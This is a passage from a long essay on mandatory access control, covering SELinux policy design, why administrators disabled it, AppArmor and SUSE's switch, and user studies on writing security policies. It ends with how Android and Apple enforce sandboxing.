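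In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult. The Signal project is consistent with their view, since people stayed involved in the specifications but not the proofs. It also shows that AI can help draft specifications, although someone who knows what the software is for still has to approve them.

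By a rough estimate from LOCK's records, easier proofs alone would have saved less than a tenth of the project's software labour. About 61 percent of LOCK's Gypsy lines existed only to help the proof software. If those lines took a proportionate share of the writing time, they and the verification work together took about 20,000 hours. AI would probably have helped more by making a full code proof possible and by repeating the proof quickly after each change.

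AI-written proofs would not have solved the problem that arose when LOCK became a mail guard. A guard has to move messages between security levels, so its mail software had permission to bypass the multilevel rules. The old proofs remained valid, but they showed only that LOCK enforced the rules except where privileged software bypassed them. Smith writes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant to the first guard. It became relevant again in later releases, after the team wrote a policy for what the guard itself should do.

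## How SELinux policies work and why administrators turned them off

LOCK's type enforcement continued in SELinux after LOCK itself ended. Secure Computing, which had turned LOCK into a mail guard, helped the NSA develop SELinux, and the first SELinux policy started from the company's earlier configuration work. SELinux added the same kind of type enforcement table to Linux, a general-purpose system whose owners install what they like and keep their files wherever they want. Many of them first noticed the table when it stopped something from working.

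### A web page that will not load

SELinux gives a label to every process, file, directory and network port. Type enforcement uses the part of the label called the type. The Apache web server runs with the type `httpd_t`, and pages in Apache's usual directory, `/var/www/html`, have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. The policy contains a rule along these lines:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };`

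A process of type `httpd_t` may therefore look up such a file's details, open it and read it. The kernel refuses any access that no rule allows. The policy also specifies transitions, so when the system starts the Apache program, the new process enters `httpd_t` automatically.

Confinement helps when Apache has a flaw. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* gives the example of an attacker who puts `../` into a web address to read files outside the website's directory. If SELinux is enforcing its policy, it denies Apache access to those files.

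Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* gives the example of an administrator who keeps the website in `/srv/myweb` instead. New files there inherit the type of the `/srv` directory, which is `var_t`. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that Linux checks the ordinary permissions first and then the SELinux rules, and both must allow the access. The ordinary permissions allow Apache to read these files, but no SELinux rule lets `httpd_t` read them, so visitors get the message "403 Forbidden".

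When SELinux blocks Apache, Apache's error log can wrongly report a problem with file permissions. In *Apache2 and SELinux*, a 2025 thread on the openSUSE forum, a user with a site in `/srv/http` quoted a log entry saying that search permissions were missing on the directory. The user had checked the permissions and found nothing missing. Linux returns the same "permission denied" error whether file permissions or SELinux blocked the access, so Apache cannot distinguish the two.

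The real explanation is in a separate audit log, which records the refused operation, the program's name, and the types of the process and the object. In this case the entry would show that a process of type `httpd_t` had tried to look up a file of type `var_t`, but not which type the file needs. Comparing the files with the policy's list of default labels doesn't reveal a mistake either, because `var_t` is the correct default for that location. The administrator has to realise that the list needs a new entry.

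### What each remedy gives up

The narrowest fix is to relabel the files. The administrator uses `semanage` to add `/srv/myweb` to the list of locations that hold web content, then runs `restorecon` to apply the new labels. The forum user had used a different command to change the label on a single page, and rightly suspected that the change was temporary. The next relabelling would have undone it because the list had not changed.

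Administrators can also use `audit2allow`, a program that reads denials from the log and writes rules that would have allowed them. Here it would let `httpd_t` read files of type `var_t`, and the page would load. But `var_t` is a default type for files under both `/srv` and `/var`, so Apache, or an attacker who controlled it, could then read unrelated files of that type if their ordinary permissions allowed it. Red Hat warns administrators not to try `audit2allow` first. If an attack caused some of the denials in the log, the new rules would permit the attack.

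The generated rules can also be too narrow. Electronic Design's *Don't Do It* points out that the log contains only what the program did while someone was recording it. A task that runs once a month may fail weeks after the administrator thought the problem was solved.

Finally, the administrator can stop SELinux from blocking anything. Permissive mode, which is meant for troubleshooting, logs forbidden accesses but lets them through. O'Reilly's *Using and Administering SELinux* says a machine running in this mode is not "a secure SELinux system". Disabled mode turns off the logging and labelling as well. The administrator can also make a single type permissive and leave the rest of the system enforcing.

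| Remedy | Effect on Apache | Effect on other confined programs |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the site's files | Can read the site as well | None |
| Add a rule from `audit2allow` | Can read other files of type `var_t` as well | None |
| Make `httpd_t` permissive | Only ordinary permissions apply; violations logged | None |
| Make the whole system permissive | Only ordinary permissions apply; violations logged | Same as for Apache |
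| Disable SELinux | Only ordinary permissions apply; nothing logged | Same as for Apache |

Switching the whole system to permissive mode takes one short command, `setenforce 0`, and works for any SELinux denial, so the administrator doesn't need to understand the problem. Returning to enforcing mode is harder. SUSE, a German company that sells Linux, warns in its security guide that people may label files wrongly while in permissive mode and run into trouble when they switch back. In disabled mode the system stops labelling files altogether, and Datadog's *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled* gives this as a reason never to use that mode. An administrator who turns off enforcement to get past one problem could therefore leave a machine without SELinux's protection for years.

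### From the NSA's argument to the targeted policy

*The Inevitability of Failure*, an NSA paper by Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998), argued that applications cannot protect themselves on an operating system that lets other programs tamper with them or bypass them. An encryption program is useless if a malicious program can replace it or get the data out by a route that skips it. The paper attributed the limited market for existing commercial systems with mandatory control to their "fixed notion of mandatory security", which was the Defense Department's classification levels. These systems also lacked good ways to restrict trusted programs such as the print spooler.

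Type enforcement addressed both complaints. A designer could write rules for a bank or a web server as easily as for a military office, and could give a spooler access to its queues and printers and nothing else. But the NSA's flexible form of mandatory control made the policy a lot of work to write. Someone had to identify every interaction that every confined program needed, whereas a Bell–LaPadula policy consisted of two rules and a set of labels.

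The 2000 release included an example policy. In *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*, Loscocco (2000) presented the whole system as a prototype and a starting point for discussion. The NSA chose Linux because it was growing quickly and because its open development would expose the work to wide review. At that point the developers had tested the prototype only on Red Hat 6.1.

Fedora, the free distribution that Red Hat sponsors, tried the NSA's "strict" policy in a test version of Fedora Core 2 in early 2004. The strict policy covered everything on the machine. *please try SELinux again* (Walters, 2004) reported, based on conversations at Red Hat's office, that "a high percentage of Fedora developers" seemed to have disabled it. SELinux was off by default by the next test version, according to a release announcement quoted in *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*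 (Jones, 2004).

Dan Walsh gave Red Hat's explanation in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*. The trial had exposed hundreds of problems in the policy, and SELinux conflicted with the rest of the system on machines that users had customised in unexpected ways. The Fedora developers concluded that no single strict policy could fit so many different setups. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) quotes their view that managing the strict policy on anything but a default installation would require local expertise.

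Fedora's developers replaced the strict policy with a targeted one. It confined nine network services, including Apache, and left nearly everything else in a type called `unconfined_t`, which SELinux barely restricts. If confinement caused problems for one service, the administrator could turn it off for that service and keep the others confined. Fedora Core 3 enabled the targeted policy by default later in 2004 and kept the strict one as an option.

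The targeted policy gave up much of the protection that mandatory access control was meant to provide. Walters told Fedora's developers, as a point in its favor, that it no longer restricted ordinary login sessions. This left those sessions open to Trojan horses again. The NSA's 1998 paper had heavily emphasized malicious code that arrives with ordinary data, and against that threat the targeted policy left desktop users little better off than they would have been without SELinux.

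SELinux made more sense on servers. A reader replying to Edge's article pointed out that a typical web server has only three or four programs that outsiders can reach, so confining those covers the most likely routes of attack. But another reader noted that a web server often runs many people's PHP or Java applications inside one process, and SELinux gives that process a single type, so it cannot keep the applications apart.

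### How large the policies became

Edge examined the policy for one of the nine services, `ntpd`, which sets the computer's clock. The policy needed types for the program's network port and for the file where it records the clock's drift. It also needed rules allowing the program to use every other kind of file it touched, read random numbers, open several kinds of network connection and adjust its own priority. Edge called the level of detail "rather eye opening" for a fairly simple program.

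The reader who had described the typical web server expected this work to become more useful over time, because a finished policy could be shared with everyone. That is largely what happened. SUSE (2025) advertised more than 440 policy modules when it announced version 16.0 of its enterprise system. A module usually holds the types and rules for one program or service, so the coverage was far wider than Fedora's nine services in 2004. SUSE did not have to write all of this policy itself. According to a post in *openSUSE Leap*, a forum thread about choosing between security systems, SUSE's community distribution uses Fedora's policy with some changes.

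When something fails, an administrator has to search the policy's types and rules, and the number of modules is a poor guide to how many of those there are. `ntpd` alone needed a long list of them. A blogger's remark that Fedora's policy package holds "tens of thousands of policies" gives an idea of the scale, but it is only an impression.

### How many machines enforced the policy

In February 2008 Fedora published figures from Smolt, a program that collected data about users' machines. *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reported that SELinux was enabled on 162,262 of 347,347 machines, or 46.7 percent. Someone on the mailing list took this to mean that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

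The total was useless for that purpose because Smolt had collected SELinux data only since Fedora 8 and, as Walsh (2008) explained in the same thread, counted every older machine as disabled. The data had other faults too, since Morris found only 136,719 machines running versions that should have reported the setting, fewer than the number recorded as enabled. Morris's figure for Fedora 8 alone was 94 percent.

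That is a much better result for SELinux, but Morris confirmed that "enabled" included machines in permissive mode, so at most 94 percent were in enforcing mode. Fedora also enabled SELinux by default, so the figure includes users who never changed the setting. Another participant, Nemoy (2008), estimated that Smolt covered about a tenth of Fedora's users, and most of the machines reporting to it were desktops and laptops.

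There is even less data for servers. When someone asked what share of CentOS machines had SELinux on, Pierce (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, didn't believe anyone had done such a survey and said CentOS had no way to collect the data. Nobody seems to have published a good count of machines in enforcing mode since.

Even an accurate count of systems with SELinux disabled would not show who had disabled it. Ctrl blog reported that two hosting companies, Linode and Vultr, supplied their Fedora servers with SELinux disabled until Fedora 27, so their customers had it off without ever having struggled with it.

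### AppArmor and SUSE's change of side

SELinux's main rival on Linux, AppArmor, also enforces mandatory rules on individual programs, but it identifies files by their paths, so administrators have no labels to get wrong. To let a confined Apache read the moved website, an administrator adds a line naming `/srv/myweb` to Apache's profile. Ubuntu has shipped AppArmor by default since 2007 and Debian since 2019, according to Linux Journal's *Securing Linux*.

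The security objection to identifying files by path is that a Linux file can have several paths, and a program can rename or move it. If another program moves a private file into `/srv/myweb`, or gives it a second path there, AppArmor's rule lets Apache read it. SELinux stores the label with the file, so the private file keeps its old type and Apache still can't read it.

That same property causes one of the most common SELinux mistakes. Someone writes a web page in their home directory and moves it to `/var/www/html`. The page keeps its home-directory type, so Apache cannot read it. SELinux cannot distinguish this intended move from the other, unintended one.

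The advantage of labels is also limited. A copy, unlike a moved file, normally takes the type of the directory it lands in, so a program that is allowed to read the private file and write to the web directory can still expose its contents. An attacker who controls only Apache cannot exploit the weakness in AppArmor unless the profile lets Apache link or move the private file, or the attacker can trick another program into doing it.

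walex (2025), in *Simpler is usually more secure, but incentives are for complexity*, a comment on the news site LWN, made the case for AppArmor on security grounds. People are less likely to misconfigure a simple system or turn it off, and SELinux's types sit at a level above the actual files, so someone has to maintain a mapping between the two. A path rule that stays on does protect a machine better than a label rule that someone has disabled. How often people disable each system is the missing number again.

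SUSE had long favored AppArmor. As late as version 12 of its enterprise system, SUSE wrote in its documentation that customers were asking for SELinux but that it did not plan to make SELinux the default in the near future (rahulsundaram, 2023, *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*). In February 2025, its community distribution openSUSE Tumbleweed made SELinux the default. New installations would enforce it unless the user chose AppArmor, while existing machines would stay as they were (DeMaio, 2025, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*). SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0 followed in November, also with SELinux in enforcing mode. Users of openSUSE Leap 16 can no longer select AppArmor during installation, though they can switch to it afterwards.

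SUSE said it chose SELinux for its finer control and its greater use in high-security settings, such as Android phones. Someone replying to walex suggested that SELinux had become the safe choice because it had so much documentation and log-analysis software. These reasons don't imply that SELinux had become easy to use. In *Ubuntu next?*, lobachevsky (2025) hoped all distributions would settle on one system. The maintainer of another mandatory-control module for Linux replied that SELinux's very fine control often does not suit the problem.

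SUSE made exceptions where the policy did not fit. Its edition for SAP, business software that often holds a company's accounts and payroll, runs SELinux in permissive mode "to maintain compatibility with SAP workloads", according to the release notes. People who play Windows games on openSUSE Leap may need an extra policy package, according to openSUSE's release notes (2025). Within two weeks of the enterprise release, SUSE's *Recommended update for selinux-policy* (2025) delivered 21 fixes to the policy, and an update in January brought 18 more. SUSE rated both updates critical. These fixes show that the policy needed constant upkeep, although frequent fixes are normal for a new release. SUSE could do most of that upkeep for its customers.

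### The dispute over complexity

Ctrl blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* makes the fullest case against SELinux, and it comes from a blogger who had defended the system for years. It describes two weeks in which policy changes, software updates and the blogger's own configuration changes caused a series of failures. One machine would not boot. A mail server sent out an empty newsletter because the program that signed messages could no longer reach the one that sent them. A test version of Fedora 36 locked the blogger out of a laptop. Eighteen years earlier, the O'Reilly handbook had listed users being unable to log in among SELinux's problems.

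The blogger's main complaint was that SELinux "doesn't enforce my policies". On a Fedora machine, the central authority is in practice the distributor, which has never seen the machine and can change the rules with any update. The new policy may then conflict with rules that the owner added with `audit2allow` months earlier and whose purpose has been forgotten.

The post wrongly says there is nowhere to look up the rules. A program called `sesearch` lists them, and Red Hat's *Configuring SELinux for applications and services with non-standard configurations* shows how to use it. The post also confuses the type of the web server's program file with the type of the running process, which is the one the kernel checks. Someone who had used and defended SELinux for years still made this mistake, which tends to support the post's complaint.

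Defenders of SELinux mostly say that people turn it off because they don't know enough about it. *Don't Do It* says people who recommend disabling SELinux are usually "too lazy to figure out why" a program fails, but concedes that good introductions are hard to find and that the books are daunting. In a 2006 exchange on a Fedora list, one user complained of obscure names, poor documentation and awful logging. White (2006), in *SElinux*, replied that he would not want to tell a client he had turned off a security system because he lacked the knowledge to maintain it.

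Training would help with the moved website, which takes two commands to fix once the administrator knows about labels, but it would not have helped much with failures caused by the policy itself. The Fedora developers who turned SELinux off in 2004 were not beginners, and the policy they were testing had hundreds of faults. Corsepius (2010), in *SELinux*, took a middle position, arguing that nothing was fundamentally wrong with SELinux but that its tools were not ready for ordinary users and Fedora's policy had bugs.

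Another defence of SELinux, that it only exposes complexity already in Linux, is partly right. The `ntpd` program really does use all the files and connections listed in its policy, and any system that confined it as tightly would have to account for them. But the moved website failed because of the separate list that connects locations to types, which exists only because SELinux uses labels. Apache was doing nothing new, and the policy already allowed it to read web pages.

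When openSUSE announced its change, commenters in the mailing-list thread under Hu (2025), *Announcement*, repeated much of the 2006 argument. One user called SELinux "unmanageable by the regular user", and another found that all their games had stopped working. A contributor who had helped bring SELinux to openSUSE replied that he had used it daily for five years, games included, with no real issues. Someone else objected that AppArmor lets users switch off one troublesome profile, whereas SELinux is in practice all or nothing. SELinux can also exempt a single program, and ManKier's *httpd_selinux* notes that `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` does this for Apache. But a user who has never heard of the command can only keep SELinux fully on or turn it off entirely.

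Threads like these show that certain failures happen and that some people respond by turning SELinux off. They cannot show how common either is, because people rarely write to a mailing list to report that nothing went wrong. People also copy advice to disable SELinux from one another, so a hundred posts recommending it may reflect far fewer actual problems. Neither the satisfied contributor nor the people with broken games can be taken as representative.

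Companies' decisions are better evidence because they had more expertise and more to lose. Red Hat employed SELinux developers and still gave up on making the strict policy Fedora's default. SUSE advertised SELinux enforcement but left it off for SAP. Trend Micro, which sells security software, requires its agent to run unconfined so that it can protect the whole computer. It warns that any change to the default policy could block the agent, which gives customers a reason not to write any SELinux rules.

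## Experiments on whether people can write security policies

To test whether ordinary administrators can write a working policy, researchers have given people a program, a security tool and a time limit. These experiments address the question more directly than arguments on mailing lists, which could not settle it because nobody counted the successes. Participants could not predict everything the program would need, could not tell what had gone wrong when the tool blocked it, and granted too much access to make the error stop.

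### A browser and a disguised Trojan horse

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own system, FBAC-LSM. Thirty-nine people completed it, mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. They rated their knowledge of Linux at an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, though some managed Linux systems for a living.

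Each participant used all three systems in random order, for up to about an hour each, to confine two programs. One was the Opera browser, which still had to open web pages, download files and use a chat service. The other was a Tetris-like game that the researchers had turned into a Trojan horse that tried to read the system's password file, change settings and connect to other machines. The researchers had loosened the ordinary file permissions, so only the participant's policy could stop the game.

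For SELinux, participants generated a skeleton policy in a graphical tool, used the command line to add rules from the log, and edited a file by hand to turn enforcement on. AppArmor recorded what the program did in a trial run and asked the participant to allow or deny each action. With FBAC-LSM, participants wrote the policy before running the program. They chose descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game", each standing for a ready-made set of permissions, and filled in details such as the download folder.

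| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy on Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced one, and Opera could open web pages | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Enforced one, and Opera could use chat | 1 of 31 | 8 of 38 | 19 of 39 |
| Enforced a policy on the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Enforced one, and the game was playable | 2 of 9 | 19 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
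| Game could read the password file | 9 of 9 | 28 of 38 | 9 of 39 |
| Average usability score out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

The usability score comes from a standard ten-item questionnaire, on which researchers generally treat anything below 50 as unacceptable and about 70 as passable.

The SELinux results for Opera are, if anything, too favorable, since they leave out seven machines that froze at startup, apparently because of rules the participants had written. The results for the game are limited because Fedora already had a policy for it that blocked any new one, and the researchers had to discard 22 people's results. Most participants missed the conflict because the command-line tools reported it obscurely, and the researchers had also missed it when they set up and piloted the study. Fedora's existing policy did not protect against the Trojan horse either.

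Schreuders and colleagues had an interest in FBAC-LSM doing well, so they did not tell participants who had made it, and they asked a pilot group to look for bias in the instructions. However, the study partly compared writing a policy with choosing one that an expert had already written. It deliberately left out the ready-made policies that come with SELinux and AppArmor. Ready-made permissions also spread their author's mistakes. An error in the "Web Browser" description helped leave Firefox's saved form data open to Opera on 38 of the 39 FBAC-LSM machines.

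An independent test of a similar idea went less well. In 2006 DeWitt and Kuljis asked ten people to try Polaris, a system designed to confine Windows programs and be easy to use. It scored 44 on the same questionnaire, according to Schreuders and colleagues.

### Predicting what a program needs

Developers might do better than these participants because they can read the program's code. Alhindi and Hallett (2025) tested this in *Playing in the Sandbox* using seccomp, a Linux feature that lets a program limit which system calls (requests to the kernel) it can make from then on. They spent months recruiting seven developers who had used seccomp before, and paid each about $250 for a 90-minute session. The developers were asked to restrict a 115-line program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the answer and renames the log when it gets too long.

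Six of the seven had a working filter within the hour. Alhindi and Hallett had expected the filters to be similar because the program was so simple, but no two were the same. The filters covered between 9 and 27 system calls.

Most participants wrote their filters from the output of a tracer, which lists a program's system calls as they happen. Like the logs used to generate SELinux rules, a trace misses anything the program doesn't do while being recorded. This program renames its log only once the file passes 200 bytes, so a short trace misses the renaming. One participant needed a hint to work this out. Two of the filters blocked the call the program uses to exit after an error, which would have caused a problem later.

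A trace also includes calls that the program makes only while starting up. Two participants allowed all of these. Their filters permitted 15 unnecessary calls. One of those calls starts other programs, so an attacker who took over the process could have used it to run commands.

One of those two asked ChatGPT to write the filter from the trace. Its first version allowed everything by default. The participant noticed that mistake but not the extra permissions, and took longer than anyone else who finished. This was one person using an older model, so it is weak evidence about what AI models can do now.

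Only one of the seven restricted the arguments of system calls, for example to let the program write only to certain files. Others said that such rules would break whenever the program changed, so they chose looser policies that would need less upkeep.

### Working out what a refusal means

A seccomp filter can kill a program for making a forbidden system call, and the developer then has to find out which call it was and why the program made it. One participant's filter seemed to work until the program was killed for calling `restart_syscall`, which the kernel uses to resume an interrupted wait and which appears nowhere in the program's code. The participant could not reproduce the failure. Two others allowed `lseek` without knowing what it was for, and later traced it to the way the program opened its log.

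These developers did not fully understand how Linux works underneath, but experiments with CHERI show that understanding the mechanism may not be enough. On a CHERI processor, each pointer (a value that identifies a location in memory) is a capability that limits which memory the program can reach through it. The compiler works out the limits, so programmers do not write a policy, but they must change old code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers.

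In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025), Alhindi and Hallett gave nine C programmers who were new to CHERI an 89-line program to convert. The solution was to change the types of five variables. All nine had read two introductory manuals, and the researchers had turned away four other people who had not read them or could not explain the basics.

All nine participants fixed the cause of the first compiler warning, though only one did so at the first attempt. Only six fixed the cause of the second. Changing a variable in one function made the second warning disappear, but the same mistake remained in other functions, so the program crashed when it ran. The manuals did not cover such crashes. Participants who had explained the theory correctly began changing types at random, which Alhindi and Hallett called "floundering". The participants also reviewed four proposed changes to CHERI code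 and made the right decision in 20 of 36 cases, little better than guessing. They saw each change without the surrounding program, which made the task harder than a normal review.

A longer study suggests that inexperience and time pressure were only part of the problem. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analyzed reports from 15 industry and university teams that spent up to a year moving defence-related software to CHERI. Most had some success, and the changes were small. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten to its build tools. But finding the lines to change could take a long time, and nearly every team lost time to missing, scattered or outdated documentation. One team resorted to printing messages because the debugger could not connect crashes inside an isolated part of the program to the source code.

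The teams had particular trouble dividing a program into isolated parts, which is the use of CHERI closest to writing a policy. Participants at a community meeting did not share a definition of this kind of division. CHERI was still experimental, and better documentation and debuggers should remove some of these difficulties.

### Granting too much

In the experiment with the disguised game, AppArmor's list of recorded actions mixed the Trojan horse's attempts to read private files with the game's normal activity. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Participants spent an average of 29 minutes with AppArmor, 40 with FBAC-LSM and 45 with SELinux. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious.

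Schreuders and colleagues report that 74 percent of AppArmor users let the game read the password file, compared with 6 percent of FBAC-LSM users, but only the AppArmor figure includes machines with no enforced policy. The gap is still large without those machines, with about 17 of 27 AppArmor policies (63 percent) exposing the file, against 2 of 32 for FBAC-LSM. For Opera, which did nothing malicious during the trial run, AppArmor policies were slightly stricter than FBAC-LSM ones, but many of them stopped the browser from working.

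People also grant too much access when they repair an existing system. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou gave 11 professionals and 9 graduate students five problems based on real cases in which a legitimate user could not open a file or web page. Each person solved some problems with a diagnostic tool and the rest without it. A security expert judged that 22 of the 50 repairs made without the tool were insecure.

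In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's admissions pages. Four of the ten people working without the tool added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which also had access to financial records. In another, the log showed that search permissions were missing, in a message similar to the one that had puzzled the openSUSE user with the moved website. Three people searched for the message online and copied a command that let every user on the machine pass through the directories.

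Administrators also make security mistakes when they fix access problems outside the laboratory. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied this in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* because earlier evidence was anecdotal. Shen and colleagues cite a figure of 38.1 percent for the share of real cases in which the repair introduced a security mistake. They also point out that users complain when they are locked out but rarely when they have too much access. An administrator may therefore not learn that a policy is too loose until after an attack.

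### How few developers try

In 2023, Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of nearly every package for four free operating systems, looking for programs that restrict themselves (*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, 2024). They found them in 0.7 percent of Debian packages, 0.6 percent of Fedora packages, 0.1 percent of FreeBSD packages and 1.5 percent of OpenBSD packages.

These figures understate how much software runs under some restriction. Some packages contain only documentation, and the search did not count limits imposed from outside a program, such as those set by SELinux. Between 17 and 45 percent of packages also depended on another package that restricts itself, though sometimes only for a minor function.

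Difficulty probably explains part of the low use. The developer of gmid, a small server, needed 549 lines of code for seccomp but 96 for OpenBSD's equivalents, `pledge` and `unveil`. A developer using these names broad kinds of activity and the directories a program may use, instead of listing individual system calls.

Yet even on OpenBSD, very few packages use the simpler tools. Restrictions are much more common in the system's own programs, where 33 of the 36 processes running after startup restricted themselves, compared with 5 of 120 on Debian. OpenBSD's developers control those programs and make security a priority. Most outside authors write for several operating systems and would have to maintain separate code for OpenBSD. An easy tool seems to spread when the people responsible for the software already want to use it.

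Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, expected as much in 2011 when developers of the Chrome browser wanted to extend seccomp. He objected that "people come up with cool ideas every day, and nobody actually uses them". Chrome, Firefox and the remote-login program OpenSSH do now use seccomp. Attackers target all three constantly, which gives their developers a strong reason to do the work.

### What would show that better tools are enough

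Shen and colleagues' test of a diagnostic tool is the best evidence that tools can help. The tool tries out changes in a copy of the system, lists small ones that would let a blocked request through, and shows who else would gain access. Participants using it made 1 insecure repair in 50, compared with 22 in 50 without it, and took 62 percent less time. But the tool's designers ran the test, the problems were short, and participants knew that each blocked request was legitimate. In a separate trial of 112 real cases, the tool failed to diagnose 23, including 12 that involved SELinux, which it did not cover.

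Other tools still need such a test. *Threadbox* (2025), for example, describes a sandbox meant to fix the problems that the seccomp study found with complex policies and debugging.

The existing experiments are a poor guide to how often professionals would fail. A sample of seven can show that experienced developers make a certain mistake, but not how common the mistake is. Short sessions and unfamiliar tools probably make policy writing look harder than it is for platform engineers, who maintain a company's servers full time and can reuse their work. Programs of about 100 lines make it look easier. Only the defence teams had to keep anything working for longer than an afternoon. The researchers also asked everyone to do the security work, so the experiments don't show whether people would have chosen to do it.

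A convincing trial of a new policy-writing tool would need researchers with no stake in the tool and platform engineers working on software their employers already run. Half the engineers would use the new tool and half would use existing ones. After several months and at least one major update, the researchers would check whether rare but legitimate jobs still ran, whether planted attacks failed, and whether enforcement was still on. If the group with the new tool did much better on all three, poor tools would be a main cause of the low use of mandatory controls. If that group wrote sound policies but then let them lapse, the more likely cause would be that the engineers did not find the protection worth the upkeep.

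## Systems of this kind that did reach wide use

Android phones enforce a mandatory security policy whenever they are on, using SELinux, which many administrators turned off on their servers. Google and the phone's manufacturer write the policy, so owners don't have to, and most never learn that it exists. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that SELinux was protecting more than 98 percent of Android devices in September 2020. Apple's phones also enforce mandatory rules, and kernels with proofs about their code now run in mass-produced cars and in Amazon's cloud. These cases help test the explanations for the earlier failures, because an obstacle that the successful systems also faced cannot be the whole explanation.

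### SELinux on Android

The NSA released a version of SELinux for Android on 6 January 2012, and Google invited the agency to submit the code three days later, according to a timeline from the Linux Foundation (2014). The first phone to include SELinux, Samsung's Galaxy S4, went on sale in April 2013. That July, Google added SELinux to Android 4.3 in permissive mode. Android 4.4 enforced the rules on a few crucial services, and Android 5.0 enforced them on every process. This last step increased the number of enforced domains (types of process) from four to more than 60, according to the Android Open Source Project.

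Google began with almost no restrictions and added them gradually, whereas Fedora had begun with a strict policy for the whole machine and retreated to nine services. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) examines 16,100 changes to Android's policy between 2012 and 2018. It counts both the rules and the individual permissions they grant, such as one type of process reading one type of file, because a single rule can grant thousands. In one change around mid-2013, the number of rules fell from 1,000 to 200 while the number of permissions rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. A Google engineer had made every process "unconfined" so that the basic policy would block nothing, and wrote that the company would tighten the rules over time. Google spent about a year and a half doing so, and by Android 6.0 no process was unconfined.

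Google could tighten the policy because it also controlled the programs the policy confined. In 2015 a researcher reported Stagefright, a flaw in Android's media library that let an attacker take over a privileged process with a crafted media file. Google fixed the flaw, and early the next year it split the large media service into several smaller ones, each with fewer permissions. None of the new services could write ordinary files. A Linux distributor can write a policy for someone else's media server but usually can't split the program to suit the policy.

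SELinux also plays no part in the decisions that Android asks its users to make. When an app requests the phone's location, the user can allow or refuse it, and Android's location service checks the answer. The SELinux policy only prevents other programs from reaching the GPS hardware directly, which requires no decision from the user.

Phone manufacturers have a harder job because they add their own drivers and services, which Google's policy does not cover. Very few manufacturers changed the policy for Android 4.3 and 4.4, but full enforcement in Android 5.0 forced them all to write rules. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015) reports that most found this difficult and made mistakes under pressure to get phones to market. *SELint* (2016) describes many manufacturers' policies as full of default labels, a sign that engineers had used `audit2allow`, the same shortcut that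 server administrators take.

Unlike those administrators, manufacturers could not turn SELinux off. The compatibility rules for Android 8.1, in the Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Kernel Security Features*, required every device to enforce SELinux and allowed no permissive domains. Google's policy contained "neverallow" rules, which listed accesses that no one could grant. Manufacturers had to keep these rules unchanged, and a policy that broke one would not compile.

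Within those limits, manufacturers granted too much access. Yu and colleagues collected 595,236 added rules from 774 versions of Android made by 72 manufacturers, and trained a model on Google's policy to pick out rules that looked risky or unnecessary. The share of added permissions that it flagged rose from about 8 percent in Android 7 to about 18 percent in Android 9. The model flagged rules for being unlike Google's, so some of them may have been harmless, but others made attacks possible. In one case, two added rules reopened a route that Google's policy had closed, which let attackers reach a storage driver with a known flaw. The researchers also used such rules to take control of a phone's screen-lock password. They reported problems to seven manufacturers, and four confirmed them.

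Google's own policy has also become hard to follow. By 2018 it was growing roughly exponentially, and 23 different rules granted one particular permission, so an engineer would have had to find and change all 23 to remove it. Android therefore has the kind of complexity that people complained about on servers, but the work of managing it falls to companies that employ engineers to do it. Their mistakes usually leave a phone less protected but still working.

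### Apple's sandbox

Apple's system began as an addition to FreeBSD, a free relative of Unix. Robert Watson, who led the work, writes in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) that by 2000 operating-system vendors had seen older trusted systems fail because they were slow, hard to use and hard to maintain, and above all because customers did not ask for them. Researchers were also proposing many new security models, and nobody knew which would prove useful.

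Most trusted systems were hard to maintain because companies built them by modifying an existing kernel directly. Each new kernel release could conflict with the modifications, so the secure version tended to fall behind. Watson's group instead added a general framework to FreeBSD. At about 250 points, such as just before writing to a file, the kernel calls any installed policy modules to check whether the operation is allowed. If any module denies it, the kernel blocks it. The framework has no policy of its own, so a company can write a module for its product without maintaining a separate kernel.

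FreeBSD included the framework as an experiment in 2003 and turned it on in the standard kernel in 2009, after developers had reduced how much it slowed the system. Secure Computing was an early user, in its Sidewinder firewall, and Juniper used the framework in its network routers.

Apple, which had based much of its kernel on FreeBSD, shipped the framework in Mac OS X in 2007 and on the iPhone in 2008. It included a policy module called Sandbox, which limits each program's access to files, the network and other programs. Apple wrote several standard sets of limits and used the strictest for the video decoder in its chat program. The decoder could communicate with the program that had started it and do little else.

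Sandbox identifies files by their paths, as AppArmor does, and Watson thinks this suits programmers much better than labels. Apple avoided the ambiguity that paths have on Linux because its file system at the time recorded where each file belonged, so the kernel could always work out a single path for a file in use. Apple could fit the file system and the security policy to each other because it developed both.

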